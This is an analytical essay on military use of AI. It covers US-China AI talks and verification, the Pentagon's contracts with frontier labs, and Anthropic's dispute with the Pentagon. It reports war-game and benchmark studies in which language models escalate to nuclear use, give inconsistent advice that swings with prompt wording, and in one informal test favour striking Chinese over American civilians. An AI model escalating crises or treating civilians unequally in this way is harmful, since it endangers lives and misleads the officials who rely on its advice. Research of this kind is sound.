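MAIM conflicts with Anthropic's strategy but not with military use of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to reject "a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If that is right, an American lead of 12 to 24 months could invite the sabotage that MAIM describes. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that countries adopt AI-enabled weapons and make their own drones. They offer an alternative to pursuing dominance, but would still want companies or governments to build military AI.

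### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement could limit the competition with less risk of war than sabotage would carry, if each government believed the other would comply. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The analyst Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle little more than basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on the talks in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

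During that visit, the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Both governments issued statements after the summit, so there is good evidence that China accepted the incident channel. However, the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026).

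Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wants a channel that either side could use to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On the public evidence, neither side would have to use the channel, so a government that wanted to hide an accident or a military project could stay silent without breaking any published rule.

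Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A shared testing method could later become the basis for a limit on development, but agreeing to discuss testing does not oblige a lab in either country to test anything.

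On 20 November, Bessent announced a further understanding after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". An understanding that covers every decision would rule out a drone that chooses its own target, but one that covers only major operations might permit such a drone once a person had ordered the operation.

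AsiaOne quotes neither an agreed text nor a Chinese official. The understanding is therefore best treated as a political statement that one side has described, and there is no public evidence that it is legally binding. It could still be useful, because if Chinese or American officers later proposed letting AI start a major attack, opponents in their own government could cite what the two leaders had said.

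Neither the incident channel nor the November understanding slows AI development or limits the number of AI-enabled weapons. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition and that American labs had to keep their lead. Amodei is right that diplomacy has so far not given democracies a substitute for military AI. This supports democracies having enough AI to defend themselves, but it doesn't show that they need to be far ahead.

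### How compliance could be checked

The November understanding would be very hard to verify. Satellite photographs of a drone cannot show whether its software waits for a person's approval, and an engineer could remove that step with an update. Records of past operations would be better evidence, but an army would not want to show them to its main rival and could alter them first. A person might also approve a machine's choices within seconds, without examining them. Each government would have to rely mainly on its own spies and the other government's word.

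A limit on building superintelligence might be easier to check, because training the most capable models takes large data centres and a great deal of electricity. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. Verification has worked in the past under these conditions. Their description fits a secret government project well, but not today's frontier AI labs, which train their best models for paying customers, so a training run that led to superintelligence could look like work on the next commercial product.

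Inspections can also reveal too much. An inspector who studies a lab's code may learn its secrets, and one who learns the layout of its data centres could help saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would report only whether a facility was following the rules. In terms of the race model, each side could then check the other without learning how close its rival was to winning. The idea is still speculative, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

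The checks would not have to be perfect, but they would have to be more reliable if a country could gain more by cheating. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country needs to be only 11% confident that its rival is holding back before it should do the same. If racing while its rival held back were worth 9 instead of 2, it would need to be 50% confident.

An agreement also needs penalties for violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions usually take time to hurt, so a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage within months might accept them. They would therefore suit limits on testing or deployment better than a ban on superintelligence.

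### Joint work on safety

Some forms of cooperation require very little trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues similarly want countries to share methods of controlling AI, and to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest joint work on preventing misuse and on ways to verify agreements.

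The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a lock does not make a warhead more destructive, while a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could also make it more useful to an army. Labs would therefore have to choose what to share. Tests that detect deception or dangerous behaviour would probably give away less military advantage than new training methods.

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to be most productive when the United States has a large lead. A lead could help Washington obtain concessions. A lead matters less for sharing research that a lab would want its rivals to use anyway, and a lab could publish such research while also supplying its own government's armed forces.

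## How AI models affect escalation in a crisis

AI that strengthens a country's forces could still make war more likely if it makes a crisis harder to control. That would weaken the case for AI companies supporting military deterrence, because deterrence could fail even though neither government wanted to fight, and the companies would have contributed to a serious harm. In several experiments, language models escalated simulated crises by choosing increasingly severe actions, sometimes as far as nuclear war. But small changes to the rules or the wording often changed the results greatly, so the experiments are better evidence that models are unreliable crisis advisers than that they are consistently aggressive.

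### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intended move and privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, and their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

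In 95% of the games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use, such as a limited strike on a military target. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out war.

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. If real advisers behaved like this, a threat meant to deter an enemy would often provoke it instead.

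GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training taught the model restraint that pressure can override, but could not check this from outside the company. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

### How the rules encouraged escalation

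Payne's game rewarded aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The gravest threats counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the prompt included the words "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Accidents affected 5% to 15% of nuclear-level moves and always made them more severe.

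For the 95% figure, Payne counts every option ranked at or above a tactical strike as nuclear use, but two of the higher options are only threats. A game could therefore be included without either side firing a nuclear weapon.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar crisis but let the models write their own moves and set their own goals. The two sides found ways to avoid war, even when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the freedom to write moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

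Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data on language models but little evidence of how people behave in a crisis. This is a good reason not to use the games to forecast wars between human leaders. It matters less to a lab deciding whether to supply a model, because the lab needs to know how the model behaves. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate partly because of their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

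### Models as advisers on a single decision

A military is more likely to ask a model for advice than to put it in command. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

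In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from the Chinese model ERNIE and 23% from GLM, another Chinese model. The average was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

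The models were often inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be very different. The test was much simpler than real advice, because the models could not ask for more information or consult an ally. It also did not include human experts, so it cannot show whether they would be more consistent.

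Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. In English, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch every time, even when its side was certain to win without one. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90% of runs when its side was losing and in none when its side was level or ahead.

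The prompt's wording mattered here too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when its side was winning. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent told it to reason in English, but was 37% when the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. The set-up is far from any real decision, but the results show that a model's restraint can depend on an instruction unrelated to strategy.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results:

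| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached or recommended nuclear use |
|---|---|---:|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a long crisis | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country through a shorter crisis | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a country that cannot suffer retaliation | 90 of 90 answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

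The rates are not directly comparable, since a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a question gives it only one. But nobody could have predicted GPT-5.2's behaviour in one test from a single result in another.

Newer models can also behave differently from closely related ones. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

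### Earlier experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) described the first well-known experiment of this kind. In each game, copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences. All five models escalated, with no predictable pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human ratings of its answers. These models are now far out of date, and armed forces would be unlikely to use a model without such training.

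Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Telling the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result shows that users can reduce escalation with simple changes, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether countries that escalated less achieved their aims. Other instructions can make a model escalate more, as League and Dawson found.

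*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or only state a decision. The comparison with humans makes this study more useful than most, but the experts were also playing a game with no real stakes, and their choices were not necessarily right.

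In a later study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let models answer in their own words. For most of the models, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the usual randomness in their answers did.

### Decisions faster than people can review

A model can make a crisis harder to control even if its advice is usually good. One danger is speed. Warships have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s because some missiles arrive too quickly for a person to respond. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that such automation could spread across whole battlefields over several decades. Militaries might not want this, but they would feel pressure to keep up if a rival reacted faster.

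The war with Iran shows how faster strikes leave less time to review each one. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so a single officer checking them in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners could have checked many targets before the war began. A military can therefore use AI to act faster and still review each strike, but only if it assigns enough people.

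Speed is most dangerous when a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, so he did not report the alert as an attack. An automatic response would have left no time for that judgement. Leaders do not have to make most decisions about war within minutes, so they can often slow down.

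### Deference to a machine's advice

People may also trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer.

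The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did. They were more likely to change them when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that military education helps people trust AI appropriately. The cadets may also have needed advice less because they were better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public. An aircraft recognition task also does not show how a general would treat a model's prediction of what China will do next.

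Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Better models could therefore make people less careful. Scharre adds in his CNAS article that a model might select information that confirms what analysts already believe. People were involved in both of the 2003 incidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, but partly because of automation, they did not understand what the system was doing.

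Distrusting an automated system can be just as harmful as trusting it too much. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the output of their combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Human oversight helps only if the person can tell when the system is likely to be right.

### Two automated systems reacting to each other

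Two countries' AI systems may escalate a crisis by reacting to each other, even if each system works as intended. Suppose each system responds to the other's last move with one that is 10% stronger. After 25 such responses, the latest move is about 11 times as strong as the first. Leaders would have more than three weeks to notice and intervene if the systems made one move a day, but less than half a minute if they made one a second. If each response were 10% weaker instead, the exchange would die down just as quickly, so the danger depends on how strongly the systems respond as well as how fast.

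Scharre compares automated military systems to stock trading programs, which have reacted to one another and caused sudden crashes. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply, but nobody can halt both sides in a war. The comparison shows that fast automated systems can behave in ways their owners did not intend, but not how often armed forces would let such systems respond without approval.

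Payne's games provide some evidence about how language models escalate. Two copies of Claude took their first nuclear step by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never did more than announce that they were considering nuclear weapons. But each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and a model could not tell whether its opponent had escalated by accident or on purpose. Governments have the same problem, which is why the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

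### Whether better information prevents miscalculation

Supporters of military AI can reply that many wars begin because leaders misjudge their opponents. AI that combines satellite images, intercepted messages and reports could help leaders tell whether an opponent is preparing an attack or only holding an exercise. Scharre points out that surveillance drones in Ukraine make it hard for either army to gather forces for an assault without being seen. If AI makes it similarly hard to hide forces across a whole region, surprise attacks should become less tempting.

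Good information can prevent a war that would start from a mistake, but it may not stop a government that has decided to fight. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States detected the preparations and shared the evidence with its allies. The warning helped them prepare but did not prevent the invasion.

AI predictions can also create false confidence. Cronin (2024), in an article for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese planners might dismiss American threats because they trust an AI prediction of what the United States will do. In Payne's tournament, Claude's predictions were usually close to what its opponents did. But in one game Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and GPT-5.2 won by suddenly escalating as the deadline approached. Predictions based on past behaviour are unreliable when the other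 side's situation has changed, as it often does in a crisis.

A warning system's predictions also depend on the quality of its data. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack. Soviet intelligence officers had incentives to send in reports, so they supplied worthless ones. Surprise attacks are also rare, so developers have few cases for training or testing a warning system. AI is more likely to prevent miscalculation when it helps people check facts, such as whether ships have left port, than when it predicts what a foreign leader will decide.

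### Refusing to supply models or supplying them with limits

A lab that refuses to supply any models avoids contributing directly to these dangers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the best case for refusing. It argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and it describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which better reasoning did not remove the risk.

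But one lab's refusal may only change which model a military uses. The Pentagon was running Grok in Maven within months of its dispute with Anthropic, and anyone can download an open-weight model. The replacement might be more cautious or less so. In Jensen and colleagues' test, GLM recommended nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE. Refusal would reduce the danger more if most labs refused the same uses.

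A lab that supplies its models to the military along with testing and limits can try to influence how they are used. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games that rely on language models should not inform military planning or crisis decisions without a safety case that others can audit. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question several times and varying the countries involved. They also recommend testing the complete system, including its instructions and data, because it may behave differently from the model alone. The results from Payne and Touchent suggest that the tests should also include deadlines and different languages, and should be repeated for each new version.

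Limits on AI models could depend on how they are used. The war games give little reason to withhold a model that fixes software flaws or translates documents, because it does not recommend a response to an attack. The war games are a much stronger reason to keep models from triggering retaliation or recommending nuclear threats. Uses such as summarising intelligence fall in between, because a model can influence a decision without recommending anything. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, but a person who makes the final decision can still rely on a model's account of what is happening.

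A lab may be unable to see how officers use its model on classified networks, which would weaken testing and limits on use. The lab would need the military to share test results, report failures, and stop using the model for any task where it proved unreliable.

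## What AI companies supply and whether armed forces need it from them

If every frontier lab refused to help, the American armed forces would lose access to the best models, because no government agency is known to train anything comparable. A refusal by one lab would matter less, because others sell similar models. In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, while other officials were trying to get Anthropic's strongest model for cyber defence. How much a lab's help matters therefore depends on the kind of help and who else can offer it.

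### A scale of support

Labs can support national defence in at least seven ways, listed here from the furthest from the use of force to the closest:

1. Guarding their own models, so that a rival state cannot steal and run them.
2. Reporting foreign misuse, as Anthropic did when hackers used Claude for espionage in 2025.
3. Cyber defence, which means finding and fixing flaws in software that the country depends on.
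4. Intelligence analysis, such as translating, searching and summarising what agencies collect.
5. Operational planning, in which a model drafts and compares courses of action.
6. Targeting, in which a model helps to identify, locate and rank things to strike.
7. Control of weapons, in which a model steers or fires them.

Offensive hacking is hard to place on this scale because it takes the same skills as cyber defence but can do as much damage as an air strike.

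A lab may also not know how far along the scale its model has been used. An American air strike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike.

### How the companies came to work with the Pentagon

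Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use computer vision to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors continued the work, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System.

The companies then loosened their policies. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its own ban so that American defence agencies and their contractors could use its open-weight Llama models. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

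In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic's Claude was already on classified networks, and the other companies' models followed in 2026. xAI reached an agreement for classified systems in February, and OpenAI signed one on 27 February, as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic.

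On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several mainly sell chips or cloud computing. Reflection had not released a model to the public by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the Pentagon why it had chosen the company.

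### Where each company stands in late 2026

| Company | Position at the Pentagon | Closest reported use to the use of force | Terms or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Removed by October 2026 | Targeting, through Maven | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI | On classified networks and in Maven | Use in Maven, for tasks not made public | All lawful purposes, with three "red lines" |
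| xAI | On classified networks and in Maven | Use in Maven, with its exact tasks unclear | Lawful operational use |
| Google | Agreement for classified networks | General work on unclassified systems | Lawful operational use |
| Meta | Not among the eight companies named in May | Open-weight models available for defence work | Exception for defence agencies and contractors |

Anthropic has become more deeply involved in military work than its reputation for caution might suggest. Futurism's *Killer Claude* relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built in, produced coordinates for missile strikes on Iran and ranked the targets by importance. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude had no connection to any system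 that could fire a weapon.

OpenAI says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it says that its models run only in the cloud, it controls their safeguards, and its own security-cleared staff monitor the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not allow. That keeps OpenAI's models off drones, but a model in a data centre could still help plan the movements of many drones.

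The contracts are mostly secret. Biddle sued and obtained more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted. According to one, OpenAI engineers can work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. OpenAI's amended contract has a section on oversight, but the Pentagon blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section.

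One version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was the Pentagon's draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI did not provide the final contract, so outsiders cannot check its account, but the document is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

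### The replacement argument

According to the replacement argument, a lab that refuses to help changes very little, because the military will buy from another lab. Project Maven is an early example, since it continued after Google left.

How much a lab's refusal reduces the armed forces' lead depends on how far behind the next supplier is. Suppose the best American lab is six months ahead of China and two months ahead of the next American lab. If it refuses, the armed forces' lead falls from six months to four. If four labs take equal turns being two months ahead, a permanent refusal by one of them reduces the lead by two months a quarter of the time, or by half a month on average. But if all four refuse, the armed forces lose access to every frontier model, even though each lab could have said that its own refusal hardly mattered.

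If another lab will supply the same model on the same terms, refusing neither weakens deterrence nor prevents harm. A lab cannot claim that its help is vital to national defence and also excuse that help by saying someone else would have provided it.

Anthropic's willingness to help the Pentagon may have reduced the pressure on its competitors before the dispute between the two. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI was happy to let Anthropic carry the burden of classified work. OpenAI says it held off because its safeguards were not ready. It signed with the Pentagon soon after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out.

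### What happened when the Pentagon removed Claude

The removal of Claude is the best test of the replacement argument so far. At the end of February, President Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude. According to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei did not want the forces to be "deprived of important tools" during major combat operations and offered to help with the transition.

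Many users expected the change to be slow and harmful. In a March Reuters article, one contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven that its developers had made with Claude's coding tool. The head of a government supplier said that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Some officials delayed the removal because they expected the two sides to settle.

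The transition was faster than that. By 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work in Maven had moved months earlier. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. According to a South Korean report by 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the original deadline had been the end of August, and the delay occurred because Claude was in several systems.

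It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to present the change as a success, while the users who praised Claude in March had a reason to resist extra work. Neither side published a test comparing the models on the same military tasks.

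Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's software, which could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, and a different model would not fix those problems.

Changing models can also make errors harder to catch. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple, but Kahn pointed out that experienced users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong. For a while they may look for Claude's errors and miss the new model's, which matters most in targeting, where a missed error can kill people.

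Michael concluded instead that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, since the leading lab can change from month to month. With several suppliers, the military can switch to whichever model is best and bargain harder with each supplier. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use".

### When one lab has something the others lack

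The replacement argument is weaker when one lab has a capability that no other lab can match. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that in April the White House was discussing access to Mythos Preview with Anthropic while the Pentagon was trying to cut the company off. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security. By June, agencies were clamouring for new AI tools, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026).

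The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos model and could not simply switch to OpenAI, which said in March that its agreement did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. According to an official's account relayed by Defense One, the NSA's security testers used Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to its strongest cyber models, until export controls ended their access in June.

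This episode shows that some agencies wanted Anthropic's model despite the dispute. How long the model's advantage lasted is unclear from the episode, and other labs have since released stronger models, but even a few months' advantage can be important in cyber defence.

A company's refusal can also change the terms its replacement offers, as Anthropic's probably did. After public and internal criticism of its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance, one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow.

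### Alternatives to buying from frontier labs

The government could afford to train its own models. Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, that training would take about 243 million chip-hours and cost roughly $490 million. This is more than twice the limit on each of the July 2025 contracts, but only about 0.05% of a Pentagon budget of nearly a trillion dollars.

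However, the estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and Grok 3 is now far behind the frontier. The government would have to hire researchers whom the labs pay very well, then repeat the project every few months. A government project could produce a useful model for specialised classified work, but it would be much less likely to match the labs' best general-purpose models.

Open-weight models give a military more independence because no supplier can withdraw them. But the strongest ones are Chinese, and the Pentagon would have good reason to worry about hidden flaws in them. An adversary can also download any open-weight model, so having one does more to help a military keep up than get ahead.

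Traditional contractors can do some of the work of the labs' engineers, but they can't replace the labs' models. Palantir builds Maven, yet it needed another company's model to replace Claude. Contractors are better placed to supply the small, specialised models that recognise objects or steer drones.

The government could also take partial control of a lab by ordering it to supply a model, or complete control by nationalising it. Amodei said in his February statement that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to force Anthropic to remove its limits. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that some form of government project to build AGI would exist by 2027 or 2028.

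State control can be defended on democratic grounds. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that private companies were gaining power over decisions in war that are the state's responsibility. But nationalisation would put the most capable AI and the armed forces under the same leaders, which would increase the risk of a coup or of repression. A government could also seize computers and existing models but might not get the next model, because researchers can resign.

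For now, the premise about private labs largely holds despite all four alternatives. The United States could do without any one lab with modest loss, but it could not quickly replace all of them. That would change if open-weight models caught up with the frontier or if the government took over the leading labs.

### Which kinds of support deterrence requires

A lab cannot rely on a competitor to protect its models. If China stole the best American model, it would immediately close the gap in capability, though it would still have fewer chips to run the model on. A competitor also cannot report misuse of a model that the lab hosts, because only the lab can see what users do with it. These two kinds of help are therefore the hardest to replace. They are also the least military, and a lab can provide them without a Pentagon contract.

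Cyber defence also helps deter an invasion of Taiwan, and much of the work is civilian. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure.

Intelligence analysis and planning require closer cooperation with the armed forces. The case for a lab's help with this work is fairly strong because general-purpose models are good at reading and comparing large amounts of text. The case is weaker for advice on whether to escalate, because models were inconsistent in the war games.

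Deterrence by denial needs fast targeting, but it is harder to judge whether armed forces need a frontier lab to provide it. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so a fleet moving at 28 kilometres an hour could cross it in less than five hours. Automation would greatly help a defender find the ships and assign weapons to them in that time. But computer vision and shared data already provide much of that automation, and the best figure for what language models add is one anonymous official's estimate.

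Deterrence does not currently require labs to let their models control weapons. Drones in Ukraine steer themselves with small models, and Biddle cites a New York Times report on fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. If a frontier lab refuses this work, armed forces can get most of what it would have supplied from other sources. Its refusal would matter more if coordinating a large drone swarm came to depend on a frontier model, as Amodei expects it might.

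## Who sets the limits on military use

The Pentagon wants to use AI models for any purpose the law allows, but Anthropic refused to supply Claude for two purposes that may be lawful. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. In 2026 they went to court over whether the Pentagon may also label Anthropic a danger to national security, and two courts, applying different laws, gave different answers. The rulings do not settle whether limits on military AI should come from companies, the executive branch or Congress.

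### From the January memorandum to the refusal

Before the dispute, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, although they allowed offensive cyber operations. Both limits were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

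In autumn 2025, during talks about offering Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that included the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

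Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

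The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

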